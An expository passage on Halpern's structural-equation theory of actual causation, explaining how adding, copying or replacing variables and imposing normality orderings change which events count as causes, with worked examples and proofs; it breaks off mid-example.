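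The actual value of D is 0, and A can affect the bulb only through D, so the general argument applies with E as R. S = 1 is still a cause under all three definitions, because moving the switch while D is held at 0 turns the bulb off.

But the same equation for C also fits another story. Suppose that B is the switch. When B = 1, the bulb is on if either A or S is 1, and when B = 0, it is on only if A = 1 and S = 0:

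C = (B ∧ (A ∨ S)) ∨ (¬B ∧ A ∧ ¬S).

This has the same truth table as the first equation. Both reduce to A ∨ S when B = 1, and to A ∧ ¬S when B = 0. In this story Halpern finds it quite reasonable to call A = 1 a cause, and adding variables for its two routes gives that verdict:

D′ = B ∧ (A ∨ S), E′ = ¬B ∧ A ∧ ¬S, C = D′ ∨ E′.

The bulb still depends on A under the contingency S = 0, since it is off if A = 0 and on if A = 1. When A = 1, D′ turns the bulb on, as it did in the actual case, so resetting D′ and E′ to their actual values changes nothing. A = 1 therefore remains a cause under the original and updated definitions, and part of a cause under the modified one.

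Halpern calls D, E, D′ and E′ structuring variables. They show which mechanism brought about the effect, and so distinguish two stories that the four-variable model represents in the same way. Halpern admits that the second story is less natural, but says that someone could certainly build such a switch.

Brad Weslake's lamp has three switches, A, B and C, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and lights when at least two are in the same position. Suppose A = 1 and B = C = −1. The older definitions count A = 1 as a cause of the lamp being on, even though A's setting seems irrelevant. In the contingency B = 1, C = −1, the lamp is on if A = 1 and off if A = 0. A lamp that lights when at least one position is unused follows the same rule, because with three switches and three positions, two switches share a position exactly when some position is empty. Yet under this description it makes more sense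 to count A = 1 as a cause, because it helps leave position 0 empty.

For the first story, the modeller adds a variable TWO(i) for each position i, equal to 1 if at least two switches are in that position. In the contingency above, A = 1 lights the lamp through TWO(1). Resetting TWO(1) to its actual value, 0, turns the lamp off, so A = 1 fails part (b). For the second story, the modeller adds NOT(i), equal to 1 if no switch is in position i. In the same contingency, A = 1 lights the lamp through NOT(0). The actual value of NOT(0) is already 1, so resetting it leaves the lamp on and A = 1 passes.

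Clark Glymour and colleagues offered a third example, a vote by five people on a ranch about whether to go on a round-up (O = 1) or stay by the campfire (O = 0). Their rule has three clauses:

1. If the first two voters agree, their choice wins.
2. If the last four agree and the first disagrees with them, the first voter's choice wins.
3. Otherwise the majority wins.

The first two vote to go and the other three to stay, so the first clause applies and the group goes. Under the original and updated definitions, the third person's vote to stay is a cause of the group's going, because the outcome would have depended on that vote if the second person had also voted to stay. The first would then have been alone in wanting to go and would have won by the second clause. If the third had voted to go, with the second still voting to stay, the majority would have decided and the group would have stayed.

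Halpern adds a variable for each clause that records whether the clause applies and which result it gives. The second clause didn't actually apply, so its variable can be reset to "does not apply" in the contingency above. The majority then decides, and it votes to stay, so the third person's vote fails part (b). Under the updated definition, none of the three votes to stay is a cause any longer.

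But two other clauses give the same result as the original three for every possible set of votes. Under the first, the group goes if the first person votes to go, except when the second votes to stay and exactly one of the last three votes to go. Under the second, the group goes if the first person votes to stay, the second votes to go and exactly two of the last three vote to go. When the model includes variables for these two clauses, all five actual votes are causes of the decision to go, including the three against it.

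### One new variable for each witness

In these examples, someone had to think of a suitable variable. Halpern's Theorem 4.4 shows that one can always repair the original definition by adding variables. If X = x is a cause of Y = y in (M, u) under the original definition but not under the updated one, then M has a conservative extension in which X = x is not a cause of Y = y under the original definition either.

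The proof removes one witness at a time. Take a witness with the contingency W = w, where W may stand for several variables, and the alternative value x′. The contingency must differ from what actually happened, because a witness at actual values would also satisfy the updated definition. Add a variable N that equals 1 if X = x and W = w, and 0 otherwise. The actual value of N is therefore 0. Then change the equation for Y in just two situations:

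- If X = x, W = w and N = 0, Y takes some value other than y.
- If X = x′, W = w and N = 1, Y = y.

In each situation, the equation also requires the other variables that could affect Y to have the values they would take given the values of X and W. N violates its own equation in both situations, so these situations arise only if someone intervenes on N. The new model is therefore a conservative extension.

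The old witness now fails wherever we put N. If N is in the process, part (b) lets us reset it to 0, and the effect then no longer occurs because of the first change. The same happens if N is in the contingency with value 0. If N is in the contingency with value 1, the second change makes the effect occur even with X = x′, so part (a) fails. Halpern also shows that N creates no new witnesses for X = x. A finite model has only finitely many witnesses, so we can remove them all by repeating the construction.

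For the loaded gun, the construction produces a variable N that is almost the same as the earlier variable E. N equals 1 when A loads, B shoots and C doesn't, while E equals 1 whenever A loads and B shoots. They differ only when all three act, and in that case the prisoner dies in both models.

Halpern sees technical advantages in going back to the original definition. Its causes are always single events, and when all the variables are binary, deciding whether an event is a cause is NP-complete, whereas it seems to be harder under the updated definition. But the modeller may have to add many variables, in the worst case one for every contingency that serves in a witness. The standard examples have only one or two such contingencies, but Halpern could not prove a useful general limit on their number.

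### Copying a variable

Under the updated definition, a simpler construction is enough. Suppose that X = x is a cause of Y = y and that some witness sets a variable W to a value w other than its actual value w*. We can assume that W is not downstream of Y, because setting such a variable makes no difference to Y. Add a copy of W,

N = W,

and choose some value y′ other than y. The new equation for Y gives y′ if X = x and N ≠ W, and otherwise gives whatever the old equation gave. N always equals W unless someone intervenes on N, so this is a conservative extension.

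No witness that sets W to w survives. The actual value of N is w*, and there are three cases:

- If N belongs to the process, part (bᵘ) lets us reset it to w*. Then X = x and N ≠ W, so Y = y′.
- If N belongs to the contingency with a value other than w, then N ≠ W as soon as X returns to x, and again Y = y′.
- If N belongs to the contingency with the value w, the two match. But part (bᵘ) also requires the effect to occur when we set only part of the contingency. Set N to w and let everything else follow its equation. W returns to w*, so N ≠ W and Y = y′.

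The third case depends on the stricter 2005 condition. Under the original definition, the modeller sets all the variables in the contingency together, so changing N along with W can keep a witness valid.

The copy also creates no new witnesses for X = x. Part (a) sets X to a value other than x, and for such values the new equation for Y agrees with the old one, so the copy doesn't make part (a) easier to satisfy. It can only make part (bᵘ) harder to satisfy. We can therefore copy the variables that witnesses alter, one at a time, until any remaining witness holds variables only at their actual values. No conservative extension can defeat a witness of that kind.

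A conservative extension can remove X = x as a cause of Y = y under the updated definition if and only if X = x is not a cause under the modified definition. The same is true under the original definition, because the proof of Theorem 4.4 uses the updated definition's verdict only to rule out witnesses at actual values.

In the three-variable rock model, the construction removes Billy's throw as a cause by adding N = ST and having the bottle stay whole if Billy throws and N ≠ ST. This also makes Suzy's throw a cause under all three definitions. If we hold N at its actual value of 1 while Billy throws, the bottle shatters if Suzy throws and stays whole if she doesn't. Since this witness uses only actual values, no further conservative extension can remove her throw as a cause. If we instead copy Billy's throw and exchange the children's roles in the equation, Billy's throw is a cause of the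 shattering and Suzy's isn't.

### Can an analyst obtain any verdict?

The last example is a serious objection to relying on these verdicts. Both models are conservative extensions of the same model, yet a different child counts as the cause in each. An analyst can therefore start with a verdict and choose variables that produce it. A conservative extension cannot remove but-for causes or causes with witnesses at actual values, but the cases people argue about often involve neither kind.

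The best reply is that a conservative extension can still be false. Definition 4.2 preserves the relations among the old variables but doesn't constrain what would happen under interventions on the new ones. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the modeller chooses the variables, but the world then determines the equations, which one can in principle check by intervening. The equation for BH passes such a check, since the bottle stays whole if Suzy doesn't throw and someone catches Billy's rock in the air. But suppose the copy N is a scoreboard showing whether Suzy has thrown. The model then implies that the bottle will stay whole if Billy throws, Suzy doesn't, and the scoreboard wrongly shows that she did. In fact Billy's rock would shatter the bottle whatever the scoreboard showed, so the model fails Hitchcock's requirement that the counterfactuals it entails be true.

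This reply works only if the new variable is something one could intervene on. In Spohn's example, Halpern insists that D not simply be *defined* as 1 when A = 1 and S = 0, because it would then be impossible to set D to 0 in that situation. He suggests that setting D to 0 might correspond to a faulty connection on the left side of the switch. Halpern and Hitchcock likewise require that the values of different variables not be logically related. If one variable represents whether Martha says "hello" and another whether she says it loudly, no intervention can make her say it loudly without saying it. They raise a similar doubt about a railway model with separate variables for whether a train takes the left track and whether it takes the right, since it can't be on both. They prefer variables for whether each track is blocked.

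The values a variable can take also matter. Suppose that soldiers obey the higher-ranking officer when orders conflict, and that a major and a sergeant both order them to march. If each officer can only order a march or say nothing, the model can't represent conflicting orders, so it can't include the rule that the major's orders prevail. Halpern and Hitchcock add a third option for each officer, which is to give some other order.

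Halpern also expects added variables to describe the mechanism that brought about the effect, especially when there is more than one possible mechanism. BH and PN do this, but the scoreboard doesn't. He calls this expectation a heuristic, though, and agrees with Hitchcock that building a good model is more of an art than a science.

The modeller also has to defend the choice of variables. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident must be able to justify the model, and the other side must know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. One legitimate attack is to show that the verdict keeps changing as the model grows. If the verdict stops changing after a certain point, Halpern and Hitchcock regard this as a strong reason to accept the model at that point. They expect such arguments to make the choice of variables less arbitrary, but not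 to single out one correct set.

These replies deal well with made-up copies but less well with structuring variables. Halpern says that nothing in an ordinary circuit with two batteries, a switch and a bulb corresponds to D and E, though a modeller may still find them useful. He also says that the two stories about the bulb differ only in what would happen under interventions. If nothing in the circuit corresponds to D, it is hard to see what experiment could favour D and E over D′ and E′. Where someone has built separate routes, inspecting the wiring can show which pair is right. For the ranch vote, the answer would depend on which clauses the voters adopted, and there may be no answer if they only agreed on a table of results.

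Ned Hall objects more bluntly to a bad choice of variables, although his example replaces a variable rather than adding one. In a simplified version, B copies A, E copies D, and all four variables are 1. D = 1 is clearly not a cause of B = 1. If we replace A with X, which is 1 if A and D would have agreed, then B is 1 exactly when X = D, so D = 1 becomes a but-for cause of B = 1. Hall calls this result "plainly silly", even for someone who holds that causal claims are relative to a model.

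Halpern disagrees, and tells a story in which the result makes sense. Pollsters want to know whether Betty and Edward each prefer the Democrats. David finds out that Edward does. Xavier talks only to Carol, who knows that Betty and Edward have the same preference but not what it is. The tabulator combines the two reports and records Betty as a Democrat. Here David's report is a cause of what the tabulator records about Betty. So the second model can be right, but about a different arrangement of pollsters from the one in which somebody asks Betty directly. The story therefore supports Hall's view that the choice of variables can be wrong for a given situation.

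Halpern acknowledges that adding variables has limits. In the loaded-gun example, he concedes that it seems strange for N to be 0 when A loads, B and C both shoot, and the prisoner dies. More generally, the variables from Theorem 4.4 can make a model unnatural, and there doesn't always seem to be a natural alternative that lets the original definition work. The problem is worse when the analysis is automated. When Beer and colleagues used actual causation to explain software errors, the program's specification determined the variables, and some of their examples needed the updated definition to give the intuitively correct answer. Halpern says that without a principled rule for adding variables, it is unclear how a program could do the analysis by itself.

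Rosenberg and Glymour list the subjectivity of building causal models as a difficulty of Halpern's theory, and conclude that he leaves readers with an imperfect definition and a set of "ad hoc corrections". They mainly criticize his use of normality, but the charge of ad hoc correction also fits structuring variables that a modeller adds only after seeing an unwelcome verdict. It applies much less to a variable like BH, which anyone describing how the bottle broke would have mentioned anyway.

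They also distinguish machines of known design, with settled parts and connections, from legal and everyday cases, where judgements can vary with how someone describes the events. An engineer looking for a fault can take the variables from the design, but a court often has no such list. Rosenberg and Glymour think it would be "a very bad thing" for Halpern's theory to guide legal and moral judgement.

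## How an added variable creates a cause, and how verdicts can alternate forever

Leaving a backup out of a model can hide a cause. Suppose a hospital's lights (E = 1) and mains supply (P = 1) are on, and n generators are also running, each of which could power the lights alone. A model with variables only for the mains and the lights leaves the generators in the context, where no intervention can switch them off. The lights stay on under both [P←1] and [P←0], so P = 1 is not a cause of E = 1 under any of the three definitions.

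Now add variables G₁, G₂ and so on for the generators, one at a time. Each addition is conservative, because the generators keep running unless someone intervenes on them. After n − 1 additions, one generator is still in the context, and it keeps the lights on whatever the modeller does to the others. The mains supply is still not a cause. The last addition gives

E = P ∨ G₁ ∨ … ∨ Gₙ.

Now P = 1 is a cause under the original and updated definitions, because the lights depend on the mains in the contingency where every generator is off. Under the modified definition, P = 1 is part of a cause. The full cause is the conjunction of P = 1 with G₁ = 1, …, Gₙ = 1, which is minimal because a single working source keeps the lights on.

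A verdict can therefore stay the same through any number of additions and change at the next one. A modeller who added nine of ten generators and saw no change might well conclude that the verdict was settled.

The result is stronger if the generators are on standby and start only when the mains fails, so that Gᵢ = ¬P. Adding all but one of them as variables again leaves the verdict unchanged. Once all of them are variables, the modified definition lets the modeller hold them at their actual value, 0, and cutting the mains then puts the lights out. The mains supply is therefore a cause by itself under all three definitions. It remains one in every further conservative extension, because this witness holds variables only at their actual values.

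### Suzy's promotion

Billy's rock is a kind of standby generator. In the three-variable rock model, Suzy's throw is only part of a cause under the modified definition, together with Billy's. Adding SH and BH makes it a cause by itself. The witness holds BH at its actual value of 0. If Suzy doesn't throw, her rock doesn't hit, and Billy's doesn't hit either because BH stays at 0, so the bottle stays whole:

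[ST←0, BH←0] gives SH = 0 and BS = 0.

Perhaps surprisingly, the added variable that makes Suzy's throw a cause is BH, which describes Billy's rock. If the modeller adds only BH, with BH = BT ∧ ¬ST and BS = ST ∨ BH, her throw is a cause. If the modeller adds only SH, with BS = SH ∨ BT, her throw is still just part of a cause, because the bottle shatters without it as long as Billy throws.

Halpern explains that, under the modified definition, the actual value of some variable has to reveal the causal influence. If the model lacks such a variable, the modeller may have to add one to get the right answer. For example, in Weslake's lamp case, switch A is in position 1, and B and C are both in position −1. If the model has variables only for the switches and the lamp, A's setting is not even part of a cause under this definition. Moving A alone doesn't turn the lamp off, because B and C are still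 in the same position. B and C are each but-for causes, so no minimal conjunction can contain A with either of them.

That verdict is right if the lamp lights because two switches match, but it seems wrong if the lamp lights because some position is empty. Adding a variable NOT(i) for whether each position i is empty corrects this. The actual value of NOT(1) is 0, because A is in position 1. If we hold it at 0 and move A to position 0, no position counts as empty and the lamp goes off, so A's setting is now a cause. Under the older definitions, the modeller needed extra variables to exclude A as a cause in the first story, whereas under the modified definition the modeller needs them to include A in the second.

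In the ranch vote, two people vote to go on the round-up and three to stay, and the group goes because the first two agree. Halpern's intuition is that both votes to go are causes. But in the model with only the votes and the outcome, the second person's vote is not a cause by itself under the modified definition. If the second person had voted to stay, the first would have been the lone dissenter, and the group would still have gone under the special rule for lone dissenters. The second person's vote is only part of a cause, such as the combination of that vote and the third person's vote to stay.

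Adding Halpern's variables for the clauses of the voting rule changes this. The lone-dissenter clause did not actually apply, so we can hold its variable at "does not apply". If the second person then votes to stay, the majority decides and the group stays. The second person's vote is therefore now a cause. The three votes to stay were each part of a cause before, but no longer are.

### When the new cause is the wrong one

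Adding a variable can also produce a bad verdict. In an example from Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch, and an approaching train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives just as it would have otherwise. In a model with variables for the flip (F), the track taken and the arrival (R), flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival under any of the definitions.

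Suppose the modeller instead uses separate variables for whether the train takes each track:

RT = F, LT = ¬F, R = RT ∨ LT.

The train actually takes the right-hand track, so LT = 0. If we hold LT at 0 and suppose that the engineer doesn't flip the switch, the train takes neither track and never arrives. F = 1 is therefore a cause of R = 1 under all three definitions.

These are the equations of the rock model if we assume that Billy throws and let BH depend directly on Suzy's throw. The flip corresponds to her throw, the right-hand track to her rock's hitting, and the left-hand track to Billy's rock's hitting. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore count the flip as a cause if it counts Suzy's throw as one. Halpern appeals to normality to exclude the flip, since a train that fails to go left when the switch is set to the left is less normal than what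 happened.

A third model of the railway adds variables for whether each track is blocked, LB and RB, both actually 0. Under the original and updated definitions, F = 1 is again a cause of the arrival, because with the left-hand track blocked the train arrives only if the engineer flips the switch. Halpern points out that F = 1 is not a cause under the modified definition, which doesn't allow the modeller to block a clear track when testing F = 1 alone. It is still part of a cause, the conjunction F = 1 ∧ LB = 0, since the train fails to arrive if the engineer doesn't flip the switch and the left-hand track is blocked, and neither change is enough by itself.

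In an equally awkward example from Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives, as he would have if the bodyguard had done nothing. In a model with variables only for the antidote and survival, the antidote is not a cause of survival. If we add a variable for the poison and hold it at its actual value of 1, survival depends on the antidote. The antidote then becomes a cause under all three definitions, although it only counteracts poison that would not have been added without it.

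Adding more variables cannot reverse the last verdict, or the one about the train when LT and RT are variables. Both rest on witnesses that hold variables fixed only at their actual values, and every conservative extension preserves such witnesses. Someone who rejects these verdicts has to remove or replace variables, or change the definition.

### Replacing a variable

Hall's example of a badly chosen variable may look like another case in which a new variable creates a cause. But Hall replaced A with X, which records whether A and D agree, and this made D = 1 a but-for cause of B = 1, which no conservative extension could do. The two models disagree about variables that they share:

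| Intervention | B in the model with A | B in the model with X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| [D←0] | 1 | 0 |

No model is a conservative extension of both models, because it would have to give B two different values under [D←0]. If the modeller keeps A and adds X, with B still copying A, then D = 1 is not a cause of B = 1 under any of the definitions, because B depends only on A and changing D does not affect A.

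Halpern replied to Hall with the story of the pollsters, in which the second model is the right one. One could test which model fits a given poll by changing David's report about Edward and checking whether the record for Betty changes. But experiments on the old variables could not distinguish the two extensions of the rock model that gave opposite verdicts on Suzy and Billy, because those extensions agree about all the old variables.

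Giving an existing variable more possible values can also create causes. Jonathan Livengood considers a vote that one candidate wins by 17 to 2. The two votes for the loser are not causes of the victory. But if voters could also have chosen a third candidate, each of those two votes is a cause under the original and updated definitions, even though nobody chose the third candidate. In the contingency where eight of the winner's supporters vote for the third candidate, the winner leads that candidate by 9 to 8, and one more switch from the loser to the third candidate produces a tie. Under the modified definition, the two votes are not causes with or without the third option. Halpern still thinks an extra option should sometimes matter, since people do say that Al Gore lost the 2000 US presidential election because of Ralph Nader.

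In a similar example from Halpern, one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. If the first company could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, the second company's dumping is not a cause of the deaths. If the first could also have dumped 50 kilograms, the second company's dumping is a cause under the original and updated definitions, because with 50 kilograms from the first company, the second company's 60 would have raised the total from a survivable 50 to a lethal 110.

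### A verdict that never settles

In each example so far, the verdict changed only once. Halpern's Theorem 6.1 shows that under the updated definition it can keep changing forever. He constructs models M₀, M₁, M₂, …, each a conservative extension of the one before, in which A = 1 is a cause of B = 1 in the odd-numbered models but not in the even-numbered ones. The first four models show how this works. The context throughout is U = 1, which makes A = 1.

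In M₀, A and B are both 1, and neither depends on the other. Changing A leaves B at 1, so A = 1 is not a cause of B = 1.

**M₁.** Add a variable X₁ that equals 1 unless someone intervenes on it, and let B = A ∨ X₁. The values of B are:

| X₁ | B if A = 0 | B if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Intervening on A alone keeps us in the first row, where B is 1 as in M₀, so the extension is conservative. Setting X₁ to 0 moves us to the second row, where B depends on A, so A = 1 is now a cause of B = 1. X₁ is a backup that was left out of M₀, like the last generator in the hospital.

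**M₂** adds a variable Y₁, with the equation Y₁ = X₁. B is 0 in just two cases: when A, X₁ and Y₁ are all 0, and when A = 1 and X₁ ≠ Y₁.

| X₁ | Y₁ | B if A = 0 | B if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When Y₁ follows its equation, only the first and last rows can occur. These rows match the table for M₁, so this extension is also conservative.

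To show that A = 1 is a cause, we would need a contingency in which B = 0 when A = 0. Only the last row provides one, and there are two ways to reach it.

- Set both X₁ and Y₁ to 0. Part (bᵘ) of the updated definition also tests parts of this contingency. If we set only Y₁ to 0, X₁ returns to 1, and the second row gives B = 0 even though A = 1.
- Set only X₁ to 0 and let Y₁ copy it. Y₁ then belongs to the process, so part (bᵘ) lets us reset it to its actual value of 1. The third row gives B = 0 even though A = 1.

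Both witnesses fail, so A = 1 is no longer a cause. Halpern's proof covers only the first witness. Setting only Y₁ to 0 also fails, because X₁ stays at 1, so B is 1 when A = 0.

**M₃** adds X₂, which also equals 1 unless someone intervenes, and makes B also equal 0 whenever A and X₂ are both 0. Without an intervention on X₂, the old variables behave as before. But in the contingency X₂ = 0, with X₁ and Y₁ at their usual value of 1, B equals A. Resetting X₁ or Y₁ to its actual value makes no difference, so A = 1 is again a cause.

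M₄ then adds a copy Y₂ = X₂. When A = 0, B is 0 if both members of either pair, (X₁, Y₁) or (X₂, Y₂), are 0. When A = 1, B is 0 if the members of either pair differ. Any contingency that gives B = 0 when A = 0 has to set both members of some pair to 0, so it fails for the same two reasons as in M₂. M₅ adds X₃, M₆ adds Y₃, and so on.

Halpern also gives a recipe for starting such a sequence from almost any other model, provided that A = 1 and B = 1 actually hold, A is not downstream of B, and A = 1 is not already a cause of B = 1 under the modified definition. We first add a variable X whose actual value is 1 and make B = 0 whenever A and X are both 0. This makes A = 1 a cause under the updated definition if it wasn't one before. We then copy the variables that the witnesses alter, as in the general method for removing causes, until none of the witnesses works. Neither step makes A = 1 a cause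 under the modified definition, so we can repeat them indefinitely.

Under the updated definition, a single event that is a cause with a witness at actual values remains a cause however the model grows. If an event has no such witness, and it and the effect meet the other two conditions, the verdict can alternate forever as variables are added. In the five-variable rock model, Suzy's throw is an event of the first kind and Billy's is of the second. Most people agree with the verdict in that model that Billy's throw is not a cause, but it is no more secure than the verdict in the three-variable model that his throw is a cause.

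### The other two definitions

Under the modified definition, A = 1 is not a cause by itself in any of these models, because B stays at 1 when A changes, whichever other variables are held at their actual values. But whether A = 1 is *part of* a cause alternates from one model to the next. In M₁ the conjunction A = 1 ∧ X₁ = 1 is a cause, just as the two throws together are in the three-variable rock model.

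In M₂, Y₁ = 1 is a but-for cause, because setting Y₁ to 0 while A and X₁ are 1 gives B = 0. X₁ = 1 is also a cause by itself, with the witness that holds Y₁ at 1. No minimal conjunction can therefore include A = 1 with either of them, and A = 1 is not enough alone, so it is not part of any cause. In M₃ it is part of a new cause, the conjunction A = 1 ∧ X₂ = 1. In M₄ it is again not part of any cause, because X₂ = 1 and Y₂ = 1 have each become causes by themselves. There is no limit to how many such conjunctions A = 1 can be part of.

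The original definition gives different results on the same models. Under it, A = 1 is still a cause in M₂, because part (b) always sets the whole contingency. When X₁ and Y₁ are both set to 0, they match, so B = 1 when A = 1 and B = 0 when A = 0. The same witness works in all the later models.

| Model | Variable added | Original: is A = 1 a cause? | Updated: is A = 1 a cause? | Modified: is A = 1 part of a cause? |
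|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | None | No | No | No |
| M₁ | X₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| M₂ | Y₁ | Yes | No | No |
| M₃ | X₂ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| M₄ | Y₂ | Yes | No | No |

This doesn't mean the original definition is more stable. To remove A = 1 as a cause under it, the modeller needs a variable like the one in Halpern's Theorem 4.4, which records whether the candidate and a particular contingency occur together. For M₁ this variable is N₁ = A ∧ ¬X₁, with B = X₁ ∨ N₁. Using such variables instead of the copies makes the verdict alternate under all three definitions, as the next example shows.

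### A bodyguard and a series of assassins

Halpern also reads the construction as a story about a bodyguard and a series of potential assassins. A = 1 means that the bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, Xⱼ = 1 means that assassin j does not add poison, and B = 1 means that the victim survives. No assassin actually adds poison.

The copies fit this story badly. Y₁ would have to be something like a label on the cup showing whether the first assassin has added poison, and the antidote would have to kill the victim whenever the label was wrong. The variable from Theorem 4.4 is much more natural. N₁ = 1 means that the antidote neutralizes the first assassin's poison, which is what PN meant in the earlier model with one assassin. The sequence then runs as follows.

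1. With no assassin in the model, the victim survives whatever the bodyguard does, so the antidote is not a cause of his survival.
2. Add the first assassin, with B = A ∨ X₁. This is the earlier three-variable model, in which the antidote is a cause under the original and updated definitions and part of a cause under the modified one.
3. Add N₁, with B = X₁ ∨ N₁. As with PN, the antidote is then not even part of a cause under any definition.
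4. Add a second assassin, with B = (X₁ ∨ N₁) ∧ (X₂ ∨ A). If this assassin added poison and the first did not, the victim's life would depend on the antidote. The antidote is again a cause under the older definitions and part of one under the modified definition.
5. Add N₂ = A ∧ ¬X₂, with B = (X₁ ∨ N₁) ∧ (X₂ ∨ N₂). For the victim to die without the antidote, some assassin must add poison that nothing neutralizes, so some Xⱼ and Nⱼ are both 0. Bringing back the antidote doesn't help if Nⱼ stays at its actual value of 0. The antidote is once more not even part of a cause.

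A third assassin restores the antidote as a cause, and so on for as many assassins as the modeller cares to imagine.

The assassin sequence is harder to dismiss as a logician's trick than the sequence with the copies, where the equations for B make sense only as a way of defeating particular witnesses. Each variable in the assassin sequence describes something that could happen, and each equation matches what a chemist would expect. Someone could in principle test the equation for N₁ by adding both poison and a batch of antidote that has lost its strength.

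The assassin sequence suggests that the alternation would stop if the modeller added Xⱼ and Nⱼ together. The antidote would then not be a cause at any stage. On this view, the models in steps 2 and 4 are unfinished, because they include a threat but leave out whether the antidote ever neutralized it. But nothing in the definitions requires a modeller to add the two together, and the unfinished models contain no false counterfactuals. For instance, it is true that if the second assassin had added poison, the victim would have died without the antidote.

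### Halpern's reply

Halpern calls the alternation disconcerting but doesn't think it is a real problem. A child may begin by believing that throwing a rock is enough to shatter a bottle, then learn that the rock has to hit the bottle, and later learn about other features that matter. Causal judgements can and should change as the child learns more. But Halpern expects the process to end fairly soon in practice, because very few new features make a difference. Most matter only in highly abnormal circumstances, and if they mattered more, people would probably have noticed them sooner.

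His theorem does need such circumstances. Each time A = 1 becomes a cause again, the witness sets a new variable Xⱼ to 0, a value it takes only if someone intervenes. Ignoring such possibilities is reasonable for bottles and rocks, but less reasonable for the hospital. The last generator makes a difference only if the mains and all the other generators fail, which is highly abnormal, and that is also why a modeller might forget to include it.

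Like the Halpern–Pearl definitions, James Woodward's theory in *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines causes by what would happen under interventions, relative to a set of variables. Halpern cites Michael Strevens (2008) and Frederick Eberhardt (2014), who found that Woodward's theory is similarly unstable when a modeller adds variables.

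## When assumptions about normality keep a non-cause from becoming a cause

In the bodyguard sequence, the antidote kept becoming a cause because each new assassin gave the modeller another contingency to test, in which that assassin poisons the coffee. Nobody actually poisons it, and people rarely poison coffee. Halpern shows that the alternation stops if the definition excludes contingencies less normal than what actually happened and the modeller ranks the new contingencies in a certain way. The equations don't contain this ranking, so the modeller has to add it.

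### Ranking worlds

A world is a complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables, whether or not it satisfies the equations. In a normality ordering ⪰ on worlds, s ⪰ t means that s is at least as normal as t. The ordering is reflexive and transitive, but two worlds may be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as normal as the other. An extended causal model is a causal model together with a normality ordering.

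Let s_u be the actual world in context u, and let s[X←x′, W←w] be the world that results from that intervention in u. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, add one requirement to the dependence test, part (a) of AC2:

s[X←x′, W←w] ⪰ s_u.

The effect must now fail to occur in a world at least as normal as the actual one. Part (b) is unchanged. The normality requirement was stated for the updated definition, but it also fits the other two.

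The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed in 1986 that when people imagine how an event could have been avoided, they change what was exceptional about it rather than what was routine. In an example Halpern gave in 2008, someone who usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6 arrives at 6:10 because of unusually bad traffic. Leaving at 5:20 would also have avoided the delay, but people call the traffic the cause. Halpern and Pearl had already let modellers dismiss some contingencies as far-fetched, but Halpern argued that this works only if the modeller judges them against what actually happened.

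The normality ordering can distinguish stories that have the same equations. The three-variable antidote model matches the three-variable rock model, and in both the witness is a world where both possible contributors are 0. In the rock story, neither child throws in that world, which is perfectly normal. In the coffee story, that world has poison and no antidote. Compared with the actual world, the missing antidote is more typical but the poison is less typical, so Halpern and Hitchcock treat the two worlds as incomparable. Neither the antidote nor the assassin's restraint is then a cause of survival, whereas the restraint remained a cause when the modeller added the variable PN instead.

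Halpern and Hitchcock also use the normality ordering to grade causes. They expect people to call an event a cause more readily if its best witness, meaning its most normal one, is more normal than the best witnesses of rival causes. Grading doesn't require any witness to be as normal as the actual world.

### Two conditions on the larger model

A conservative extension of an extended model has to preserve the old comparisons as well as the old equations. Halpern's condition CE says that for every context u and every setting w of any old variables W,

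s[W←w] ⪰ s_u in M if and only if s[W←w] ⪰′ s_u in M′,

where ⪰′ is the ordering in M′. The worlds in M′ also give values to the new variables, which follow their equations here. CE therefore doesn't rank the worlds in which a new variable departs from its equation, and those are the worlds that made A = 1 a cause in M₁ and M₃.

Halpern's second condition covers them. The ordering respects the equations for a variable V in (M′, u) if every world in which V departs from its equation is either less normal than the actual world, s_u, or incomparable to it.

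In M₁, B = A ∨ X₁ and the context sets X₁ to 1. The only way to make B depend on A is to set X₁ to 0, which violates its equation. If the normality ordering respects the equation for X₁, this witness is inadmissible and A = 1 is still not a cause, as in M₀. The same reasoning applies to X₂ in M₃ and to each new assassin.

### Why a single non-cause stays a non-cause

Halpern's Theorem 6.3 generalizes this for the updated definition. Suppose M′ is a conservative extension of M in the new sense, X = x is not a cause of φ in (M, u), and the ordering respects the equations for all the new variables. Then X = x is not a cause of φ in (M′, u), unless some smaller part of the conjunction X = x was a cause of φ in (M, u).

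To prove this, suppose X = x is a cause in M′, with contingency W = w and alternative value x′. Let W₁ be the old variables in W, and w₁ their values.

- The witness world is at least as normal as the actual world, so every new variable in it has the value that its equation gives. Setting new variables therefore made no difference, and s[X←x′, W₁←w₁] is the same world.
- In that world φ is false. The formula [X←x′, W₁←w₁]¬φ mentions only old variables, so by Lemma 4.3 it also holds in M. By CE, the corresponding world in M is normal enough.
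- The updated definition's part (bᵘ) covers every subset of the contingency, including those without new variables. Lemma 4.3 carries these results over to M as well.

So X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2 in M. If it isn't a cause there, it must fail minimality, which means a smaller conjunction is a cause in M.

A single event has no smaller part that could be a cause, so Corollary 6.4 concludes that, under these assumptions, a single event that is not a cause in M is not a cause in M′. As the model grows, the verdict on a single event can then change only once, from cause to non-cause. This change is still possible because the methods for removing causes use part (b), which the ordering doesn't restrict.

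The last step of the proof fails for the original definition, which tests only the whole contingency, and so does the corollary. Suppose that Y = W and that X, W and Y are all 1. X = 1 is not a cause of Y = 1, because Y doesn't depend on X at all. Now add a copy N = X and let

Y = W ∨ (X ∧ ¬N).

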